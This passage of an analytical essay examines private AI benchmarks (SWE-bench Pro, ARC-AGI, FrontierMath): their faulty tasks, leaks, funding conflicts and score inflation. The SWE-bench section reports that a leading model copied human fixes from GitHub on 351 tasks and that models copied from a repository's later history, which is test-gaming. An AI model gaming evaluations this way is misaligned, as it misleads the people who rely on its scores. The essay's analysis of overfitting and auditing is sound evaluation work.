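Each difference has a margin of error of four to seven points, so chance could explain the two differences for Claude Opus, but not the whole pattern. The two scores in each row come from similar settings, which can greatly affect the size of the drop. Morph's own table gives Claude Sonnet 4 a public score of 42.7%, which would make its drop look like 34 points, but that run allowed the model 250 turns per task instead of 50.

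On its *SWE-Bench Pro* page, Scale Labs interprets the drop as evidence that unseen code gives a more realistic measure of ability. The drop could also occur because the start-ups' code is harder. The held-out part would be a better comparison because its open-source projects are similar to those in the public part, so it could serve as a mirror set. Scale says it will not put those results on its public leaderboards.

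Copying during the test could also explain some of the gap, because a model can't download a start-up's private repairs from GitHub. When Scale revised the public part, it found that one leading model had copied human repairs from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Losing the other 114 lowered its score on the public part by about 16 points, a far larger effect than Han and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam.

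Some models could find the repair without the web, because the task files included the project's later history. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding models that copied from this history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Evaluators can prevent both kinds of copying by blocking network access and deleting the later history, as in the runs described on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Morph notes that Scale hasn't said whether its 2026 leaderboard runs had the history removed, so the size of the effect on the scores above is unknown.

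### The successor's faults

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task identified 249. More of the tasks had tests that rejected correct repairs than had tests weak enough to pass incomplete ones.

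Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent this by adding written requirements to each task. The requirements helped, since GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% without them, but they didn't cover everything the tests checked.

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale and Reflection AI, then repaired 391 of the public tasks and discarded 89. These 480 tasks are 66% of the total, but that figure overstates how often the grading was wrong. 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, often just to run fewer tests. In 141 tasks, the main fault was a requirement missing from the instructions. For example, one task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The original instructions were to fall back on the folder name, "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No system solved this task in the earlier trials, but all five systems tested solved it after the instructions mentioned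 removing the ".app" ending.

When an engineer corrected a task's instructions after an audit, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human repair, had to solve the corrected task. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, failing four. Most of the apparent limit on the best models therefore came from the benchmark itself. Memorisation may still account for some of the score, and Dan and colleagues say they cannot rule it out because the human repairs are older than the models.

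The revision covers only the public part. Deng and colleagues used the same procedure to build the other two parts, so those probably contain a similar share of faulty tasks. If 30% were faulty, that would be about 340 of the 1,134 private tasks. The commercial scores would then be too low by an unknown amount, and nobody outside Scale can find out which failures to discount.

### An audit trail for a private test

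Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would record how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the organisers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also show a second score for any subset of cleaner tasks. OpenAI's audits don't meet this standard because OpenAI published the overall results but not its verdict on each task.

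Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal tests. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one such test, Expert-SWE, but disclosed nothing about the test's contents or how it was checked.

The owner of a private test set could meet most of these demands without revealing a question. It could publish its review method, the number of tasks with each kind of fault, its precautions against leaks, and scores with and without the doubtful tasks. It couldn't list the unstated details task by task, because those details would give away parts of the answers, but outsiders would need them to judge the audit's quality.

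Publishing a random sample of tasks, as suggested earlier for PuzzleWorld's steps, would help here too, and Scale could then retire those tasks from the test. If Scale released 50 of its 858 held-out tasks and outsiders found 15 faulty, the faulty share of the whole set would probably be between 19% and 44%. That range is wide, but it would contradict a claim that only 5% were faulty. Scale can't legally release the start-ups' code, so it would need an independent auditor to check the commercial tasks and keep the code confidential.

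The time needed for review is not much of an obstacle. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 suspect tasks, about two hours each. If suspect tasks are as common in the held-out part, reviewing them would take around 475 hours.

A public test attracts reports of problems in its tasks. By September 2026, other researchers had collected 119 of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks with publicly reported problems, according to Aggarwal and Hu. Even if a private test is well audited, its owner gets no such reports without showing the failed tasks to somebody.

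## ARC-AGI: levels of secrecy, and what scores give away

The public and commercial parts of SWE-bench Pro contain different code, which makes the gap between their scores hard to interpret. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, has public and private parts that use the same kind of task. Its competitions also show how a private test can leak through its scores, even if no competitor sees a question.

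The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. This invented task is much smaller than a real one:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
1 0 0     0 0 1      0 0 3     3 0 0      5 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 4 0  →  0 4 0      5 5 0  →  ? ? ?
2 0 0     0 0 2      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     ? ? ?
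```

The numbers stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell. Mirroring the grid from left to right fits both examples, so the answer has 0 0 5 in the top row, 0 5 5 in the middle row and zeros below. Pushing everything to the right-hand edge fits only the first example, because the 3 moves left in the second.

ARC-AGI grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), every task follows a different logic and needs only basic ideas such as objects and counting. A solver gets two attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right, so blind guessing almost never works. A program can check the answers, so the benchmark needs no LLM judge.

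### Who can see which tasks

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each have four layers. The counts for ARC-AGI-2 come from eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*.

| Layer | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone | Learning the format and training systems |
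| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone | Letting researchers test their own systems |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize, and companies' servers during a test | Testing commercial models |
| Private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize and a few trusted partners | Scoring competition entries offline |

In the ARC Prize competitions, entrants submit their code to Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, and Kaggle runs it on the hidden tasks with no internet access. This excludes models that run only on their makers' servers. Under the 2026 rules, ARC Prize gives entrants their official private scores only after they have published their code, so outsiders can study how a winning program works, although they can't see the tasks it solved.

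ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set. It publishes its testing software, turns off web search, and reports the result of a single run. It accepts donations from AI companies but says that donors get no access to the hidden tasks.

### The same system on different layers

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. These results drew a lot of attention because the best competition entry that year had scored 55.5% on the private set. OpenAI said it had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training tasks, which the rules allow. The o3 that OpenAI later released was a different model. At its medium setting, it scored 53.0% on the same semi-private set, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

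Several systems have published scores on more than one layer of ARC-AGI-1.

| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, more computing | 91.5% | 87.5% | – |
| o3 preview, less computing | 82.8% | 75.7% | – |
| ARChitects (2024 winners) | 72.5% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Akyürek's team | 62.8% | 47.5% | – |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | – |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | – |
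| Icecuber (2020 winner) | 39.0% | 17.0% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | – |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | – |

Most of the submissions scored lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones. In 2024 ARC Prize considered a score overfit if the public and semi-private results differed by more than 10 points. By that rule, the scores of both the ARChitects and Akyürek's team were overfit.

But ARC Prize now says that the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 were easier than the semi-private ones, which could explain most of the drops. For Akyürek's team, the odds of solving a task fell by nearly half, from 1.69 to 0.90. GPT-4o's odds fell by about the same proportion, although ARC Prize ran it with a simple standard prompt and it solved only about five semi-private tasks. Icecuber's drop was larger. Memorised web pages can't explain it, because the program contains no language model and searches through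 combinations of ready-made grid operations. Its author may have chosen operations that suited the public tasks.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that scores dropped 10% to 20% from public to private sets. Only 13 of the 66 papers it covered reported both scores, so readers usually can't make even this imperfect comparison.

ARC Prize matched the layers of ARC-AGI-2 more closely in difficulty, and it now expects the two scores to agree within 3 points. That limit is very strict for sets of 120 tasks. If a system's true success rate is 75% on both sets, and each set is a random sample of tasks, chance alone would push the scores more than 3 points apart over half the time. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 76.11% on the public set, which it used for tuning, and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The paper interprets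 the 3-point gap as a sign of limited overfitting, but the gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the scores are also consistent with a substantial true gap.

The same paper reports 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and calls the result fully blind because no ARC-AGI-1 tasks were used during design. But the design did use ARC-AGI-2's training tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that 400 of those came from ARC-AGI-1. The hidden tasks were still new to the system, but its design had drawn on other tasks from the same benchmark.

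### How a score leaks information

If a competitor changes how a program handles symmetrical grids and its private score rises from 40 to 42 out of 100, the competitor learns that the hidden set probably contains some symmetrical tasks that the change helps solve. After hundreds of such trials, the program may fit those 100 tasks much better than it fits new ones. Inflating scores through repeated feedback from the same test set is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even when competitors never see the questions.

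Luck can inflate the top score even if nobody learns anything from the feedback. Suppose *k* systems, all with the same true success rate, take a test of *n* items. Some will do better than others by chance, and the leaderboard will show the luckiest at the top. On average, the best score exceeds the true rate by at most

√(ln *k* / 2*n*)

A single score on *n* items has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√*n*), which is 5 points when *n* is 100. The highest of *k* such scores is, on average, at most √(2 ln *k*) standard deviations above the true rate. For 10,000 systems that is about 4.3 standard deviations, or about 21 points on a 100-item test and 7 points on a 1,000-item test. Doubling the number of systems raises the 100-item limit by less than one point, so lengthening the test helps much more than restricting entries.

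The limit assumes that the items are independent draws from the kind of task the test is meant to represent, and that each item earns between 0 and 1 point. The limit still holds if the systems resemble one another. Nearly identical systems will get the same items right, so the best will barely exceed the rest and the inflation will be smaller. The inflation is also smaller when the true success rate is far from 50%.

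The formula also assumes that competitors finalize all their systems before they see any scores. Suppose a competitor submits 100 sets of random answers to a hidden test of 100 yes-or-no questions, then reverses every answer in any set that scores below 50. The sets now average about 54 correct answers. By taking the majority answer to each question, the competitor combines these small advantages and gets about 79 questions right, even though the competitor would score 50% on a new test. The formula would have limited the inflation to 15 points for 100 submissions finalized in advance, but here it is 29.

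This attack wouldn't work directly on ARC, because a random grid is almost always wrong. But a competitor whose program produces several plausible answers to each task could similarly use the scores to choose among them.

ARC-AGI-1's 100 private tasks had not changed since 2019, and all four competitions had used them for live scores. By the end of 2024, participants had received around 10,000 scores from these tasks. Chollet and colleagues called this a significant risk of overfitting, but they didn't measure how much had occurred. The 21-point figure is an upper limit on the effect of luck across that many unconnected entries, and is little guide to how much overfitting there was.

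If competitors had overfitted heavily to the private set, the table above should show their systems scoring higher on it than on the semi-private set. The ARChitects scored 2.5 points lower on the private set. Allowing for chance, their true advantage on it was probably no more than about 11 points. Icecuber scored 3 points higher on the private set, which is also well within chance. This is some evidence against very large inflation of private-set scores, but it can't rule out inflation of five or ten points, and Chollet and colleagues suspected that the two sets differed in difficulty.

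### Giving away less

The simplest remedy is to use different tasks for feedback and for the final result. In 2025, ARC Prize began reporting live competition scores on the semi-private set and scoring entries on the private set once, after the contest closes. Competitors can still overfit to the semi-private tasks, but that shouldn't help them win.

Scoring once doesn't remove the luck in picking a winner. If four finalists all had a true success rate of 88% on tasks like these, the highest of their scores on a set of 120 tasks would average about 91%.

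An organiser that has only one hidden set can restrict what competitors learn from it. In 2015 Blum and Hardt proposed a rule called the Ladder, which works like this for a margin of 5 points:

1. The leaderboard shows a competitor's best score so far, say 40%.
2. The competitor submits a new version, and the organiser scores it privately.
3. If the new score is 43%, it hasn't beaten 40% by more than the margin, so the leaderboard still shows 40%.
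4. If the new score is 46%, it has, and the leaderboard shows 45%, the nearest multiple of 5.

The leaderboard can show at most 20 improvements between 0% and 100%, however many entries the competitor makes. The random guesser in the earlier example would soon stop getting useful information, because nearly every submission would leave the displayed score unchanged. Blum and Hardt proved that the displayed score stays close to the true ability of the best entry even when competitors adapt to feedback. However, the error in their guarantee shrinks only with roughly the cube root of the number of test items, so the guarantee is very weak for a set of 100. The rule also hides small, real improvements.

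Dwork and colleagues published another method, the reusable holdout, in the same year. The organiser compares an entry's scores on a public set and a hidden set, and reports the public score unless the gap exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 points. If an entry gets 62% on the public set and 60% on the hidden set, the organiser reports 62%, which the competitor already knew. If the hidden score is 47%, the gap shows that the entry has overfitted to the public set, so the organiser reports the hidden score with a little random noise added, perhaps 48%. The organiser also adds noise to the threshold, so that competitors can't find the hidden score by testing exactly where the response changes. Each report of a hidden score uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the organiser needs new hidden tasks.

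This method requires public and hidden sets of similar difficulty. On ARC-AGI-1 it would often have flagged overfitting when the hidden tasks were just harder, and used up its budget quickly. ARC-AGI-2 would suit it better, though 120 tasks is still a small set for detecting gaps between public and hidden scores.

It is uncertain whether ordinary competitions need such precautions. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that gave entrants repeated scores on one hidden set and used a separate set for the final ranking. They compared the two scores for each entry and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Many of the entries were probably variations on the same few methods, which made a high score by luck less likely than the number of entries suggests. Entrants also had no reason to exploit the live scores, since those scores didn't decide the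 prizes.

The old ARC competitions were more exposed to score inflation because they had only 100 private tasks, while many Kaggle test sets contain thousands of items, and because they used the same tasks for live and final scores. The Kaggle evidence makes 20 points of inflation on ARC-AGI-1 seem unlikely, but it is more reassuring about the format ARC Prize has used since 2025.

### Where scores stood in late 2026

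In May 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was new, no system in ARC Prize's published table scored above 3% on it. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores that low as too low to be meaningful. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025, and Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games instead of fixed grids. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

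Most of ARC-AGI-3's games are private. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of 55 games, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and keeps another set for the offline competition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the public games are only a demonstration and deliberately leave out some mechanics found in the private ones. This makes it harder to build a system around the public games, but outsiders also can't tell from them exactly what the private test measures.

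ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3 with either a standard setup or a provider adapter. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the adapter, which uses features supplied by the model's maker, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* page and, for the standard setup, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, with adapter |
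|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates these models, and ARC-AGI-2 barely does. ARC-AGI-3 still separates them clearly under the standard setup, but with the adapter all three models score near the maximum. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027.

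Leaked questions could have contributed to the commercial scores, because companies' servers have received the semi-private tasks many times. The offline competition is some evidence that systems can score this high without leaks. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks without internet access, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and three other teams also passed 85%. If small teams can do this on tasks that no AI company's server has received, the leading commercial models could plausibly reach the low nineties without having seen the semi-private tasks.

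Models have learned a lot about ARC from public material. ARC Prize noticed that models correctly translated the numbers in its grids into colours, although the prompts didn't mention colours, according to the summary *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025). The public tasks use the same colours, so this doesn't show that any hidden task leaked, but it does mean the format is no longer new to the models.

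ARC Prize tries to detect leaks by tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the semi-private tasks leak, models should do better on them and the gap should narrow. This method worked better when scores were low. A model that scores 98.5% on the semi-private set can't score more than 1.5 points higher on the public set, so the gap will be small whether or not anything has leaked.

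The comparison is also hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones and that it expects higher semi-private scores. Yet *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones in July 2026. Familiarity with the public games could explain this, but so could chance or a mix of games that happened to suit the model. ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, so it wouldn't have flagged this one.

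Zeng and colleagues then raised GPT-5.6 Sol's public score to 95.35% by having it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Part of that score comes from selection, because they took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Keeping the higher of two scores would raise the total even if the second run were no better on average. An outsider can do this freely on public games because the scores are always available, so a public result needs a check on hidden games before anyone compares it with the official leaderboard.

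### Watching systems fail

Public ARC tasks have helped researchers understand why different methods fail. One approach has a model write a program that turns each input grid into its output, then runs the program on the test grid. Another has the model predict the output grid directly. Chollet and colleagues report that the two approaches solve noticeably different tasks, and that in 2024 each reached only about 40% alone. The leading entries combined the two.

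The games in ARC-AGI-3 produce a more detailed record because every action is visible. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the models' reasoning, and found three recurring kinds of error. Both models had scored below 1%.

Other failures happened because the model could not keep its earlier reasoning. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examines a public game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when the record grew too long. These two settings tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score. OpenAI wanted a better score for its own model, but anyone can repeat the comparison on that game.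 The result also raises a doubt about the earlier study of 160 runs, since a model that loses track of its reasoning may make mistakes that look like poor reasoning.

ARC Prize later found the same effect on hidden games (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set under the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter, which showed that the problem revealed by the public game was widespread. From the 62.7% alone, an outsider couldn't have told whether Astra had misunderstood the games, forgotten what it had learned, or used too many actions.

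ARC Prize also reports that Astra turned each game into a short set of logical rules, developed its own shorthand for tracking the state, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Readers can examine the replays ARC Prize publishes, but they can't choose a hidden game and vary it to see whether Astra relied on the rules it wrote down.

Outsiders also know less about how people do on hidden tasks. For ARC-AGI-1, researchers at New York University gave each public evaluation task to ten online workers, and for 99% of the tasks, at least one worker found the solution. Only two people had originally tried the private tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, which shows that the tasks were solvable but not how difficult most people would find them.

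A weakness in the private tasks may also go uncorrected for years. In the 2020 competition, the best entry solved 20% of them, but the entries together solved 49%, all using brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues concluded that many of the tasks were too easy to solve this way and gave little information about general intelligence. Only the organisers could see which tasks those were, and they kept using the same 100 tasks through the 2024 competition.

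## FrontierMath: a private test paid for by a company it measures

ARC Prize accepts money from AI companies but says that donors get no access to its hidden tasks. By contrast, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, and received most of the problems and solutions, which its rivals couldn't see.

More than 70 mathematicians worked on the benchmark, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of how language models do mathematics. The first version had 350 original problems, of which Epoch AI published 12 as samples. The 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. The other 50, added later as Tier 4, are research-level. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve a FrontierMath problem and several days for the hardest, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

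Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or type them into online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Expert mathematicians vetted the problems. Every answer must be something a program can compare with a key, such as a whole number or an algebraic expression, and should be too unusual to guess. For example, the answer to one version of a sample problem is 281,718,171,540.

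During a test, the model can reason and run short Python programs, using up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem. After 660,000 tokens, it has to submit an answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Epoch asks the model to explain its reasoning but doesn't score the explanation.

### Who paid, and who knew

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received shortly before OpenAI presented its model o3 on December 20.

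Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% in that presentation, while Epoch had put earlier models such as GPT-4 below 2%. On the same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support without mentioning that OpenAI had the test problems.

The LessWrong post drew attention to this in January 2025 and reported that many contributors hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that this was a mistake. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was involved, but not which one. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch could verify scores with a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing that set and hadn't verified the 25% score, although he believed it.

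In a clarification a few days later, Epoch confirmed that the set was unfinished. It would contain 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

More than a year later, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gave exact counts for the private problems.

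| Part | OpenAI has problem and solution | OpenAI has problem only | Epoch withholds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

Romer's objection applies to the 53 problems in the middle column but not to the 20 in Tier 4, which OpenAI's servers receive only when Epoch tests an OpenAI model.

### Two scores for o3

When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems, according to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana reposted. The difference from 25% has several more ordinary explanations than cheating, though some readers took it as a sign of that.

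OpenAI had used an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch used 290. Scoring 25% on the early set means solving 45 problems. If the larger set includes all 180, a model that solved those 45 would score at least 15.5% on it, even if it failed every added problem. The switch to the larger set can therefore account for at most about two-thirds of the drop.

The models were also different. ARC Prize said every released version of o3 was smaller than the one it had tested in December, and an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for practical use and speed. The released model also scored much lower on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, which OpenAI had not commissioned, so a large drop on FrontierMath is unsurprising. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have let the model work for longer or used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model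 its tools and manages its attempts.

The 10% score is some evidence against leakage. OpenAI had the solutions to about four-fifths of the problems Epoch used, so a model that had memorised many of them should have scored far higher. The score is less informative about the December model, which OpenAI tested itself.

### Leaks, steering and outside checks

An agreement not to train on the problems deals only with leaked answers. Suppose OpenAI is choosing between two training methods. It tries each on a small model, gets 12% and 9% on FrontierMath, and keeps the better method. After dozens of such choices, OpenAI has tuned its research to FrontierMath without training on any of the problems. Several commenters on the LessWrong post considered this the main danger. A rival that gets only one score from Epoch for each finished model can't choose its training methods this way.

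None of the public statements shows that OpenAI did this, and Besiroglu noted that OpenAI's employees had described the test as "strongly held out". If it did, the model might really be better at mathematics as a result, and the unfairness would be that OpenAI had a means of improving its model that other developers lacked.

A held-back subset can reveal leaked answers, because a model that has memorised them should do worse on the held-back problems. It can detect steering only if the choices favoured the particular problems OpenAI had. If they made models better at FrontierMath's style of problem in general, scores on both parts of the test would rise, just as training on half of MuSR raised scores on the other half.

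The subset doesn't help outsiders check Epoch's work, because Epoch holds it, runs the tests and reports the scores. OpenAI has paid Epoch, and so has xAI, which compensated it for testing Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Epoch disclosed xAI's support, and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the result whatever it was. Readers can use such disclosures to decide where to be sceptical, but they can't repeat the test.

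Epoch can at least limit what developers see. When it tested a Google system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, but it had no limit on how much text it could generate, so the score isn't directly comparable with Epoch's standard runs. The problems still passed through a Google system, a weakness that secure computing is meant to remove.

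### What 50 held-back problems can show

Suppose Epoch holds back 50 problems and OpenAI has the other 240. A model's true success rate is 50% on problems like the 240 and 40% on problems like the 50, a gap of 10 points. The standard error of the measured gap is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 240 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50)

or about 7.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 15. The measured gap will usually fall somewhere between −5 and 25 points. An ordinary significance test would detect it only about one time in four, and about one time in ten the model would do at least as well on the held-back problems. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small set, but even dividing the 290 problems equally would leave a margin of 11 points.

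GPT-5.4 Pro produced almost exactly this result. It solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. That difference is compatible with a large benefit from access or with none. In Tier 4, it solved only 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant, although the one in Tier 4 comes close (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07). GPT-5 Pro had shown the same tendency in Tier 4, where five of the eight problems it solved were among the 20 held back, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. These results show no sign that access helped on the hardest problems, but the held-back set is too small to rule out a moderate effect in Tiers 1–3.

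The held-back problems may also be harder or easier than the rest. Measuring the gap in scores between the two sets for a model from a company without access would help check this, since a difference in difficulty should affect both companies' models.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

In January 2026 Epoch corrected two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and the other with a faulty question. It also fixed a sample problem that had been printed differently from what its author intended, and that several models had solved correctly as printed. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark, and that a thorough human review would follow.

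The final count of problems with errors was higher, at 147 of the original 350. On June 12 Epoch released a second version that corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. It removed another 12, leaving 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

This was 19 months after the announcement, and expert vetting had missed all of the errors. SWE-bench Verified had faulty tasks too, but outsiders could look for them. Apart from FrontierMath's developer, only OpenAI had most of its questions and solutions.

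The errors make older scores hard to interpret. If all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score would have been about 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the uncorrected version, while Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected one, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Much of the rise probably reflects better models, since GPT-5.5 also reached about 75%, but the scores alone don't show how much came from corrections to the answer key.

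OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, which corresponds to one failure on the 41 private problems. Tier 4 can still distinguish between weaker models, but it can measure almost no improvement beyond this score.

### Learning from failures nobody can see

Epoch AI publishes full logs only for the sample problems, but it can learn something about the private ones by running a model repeatedly. Over 32 runs on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, GPT-5 solved 85 problems in one run and 134 at least once. It therefore solved more than a third of those 134 problems only some of the time, which suggests unreliability rather than missing knowledge.

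Epoch also found that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and treated the rest as a sign of what models couldn't yet do. It later found errors in about 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. The unsolved problems and the faulty ones aren't necessarily the same, but models probably failed some problems because the answer key was wrong.

Other failures had nothing to do with mathematics. When Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted those as wrong. Without Epoch's notes on the errors, a reader would have taken them for failures of reasoning.

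GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch allows models to look up mathematical papers, so this wasn't cheating, but it shows that published work can make a problem easier even when the problem itself is private.

None of this shows whether a model's argument was sound. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes the general objection that tests like FrontierMath grade answers but not reasoning. A model might compute a few small cases, spot a pattern and extend it to the right number without being able to prove the pattern holds.

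First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, has experts read whole solutions. In October 2026, 30 reviewers graded five systems on ten problems. GPT-6 Astra got seven right, but the reviewers found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions. First Proof then published the problems, the solutions, the referees' reports and the logs, so other mathematicians can dispute the grades. The project needs new problems for every round.

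### Problems with no answer key

Epoch's newer tests use problems that nobody has solved. Each problem in its Open Problems collection comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even when no solution is known. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. There are far too many possible grids to search them all, but a computer can quickly check the 222,778 pairs of rows in a proposed answer. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited a solution to three people and Claude.

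OpenAI is the only company to have bought access to the verifiers, but Epoch owns the collection. Until someone solves a problem, there is no answer to leak, so a company can't pass the verifier by having seen the answer in advance. But it can make thousands of attempts and announce only the one that succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

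Failures are even harder to interpret than on the original benchmark. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept. Epoch withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions. It also withdrew the first problem that AI had solved, a conjecture from a 2019 paper, because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. That judgment may be right, but making it after AI had solved the problem invites suspicion.

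Epoch went further with FrontierMath Erdős by publishing all the problems and its testing software. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so the argument is graded as well as the conclusion. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

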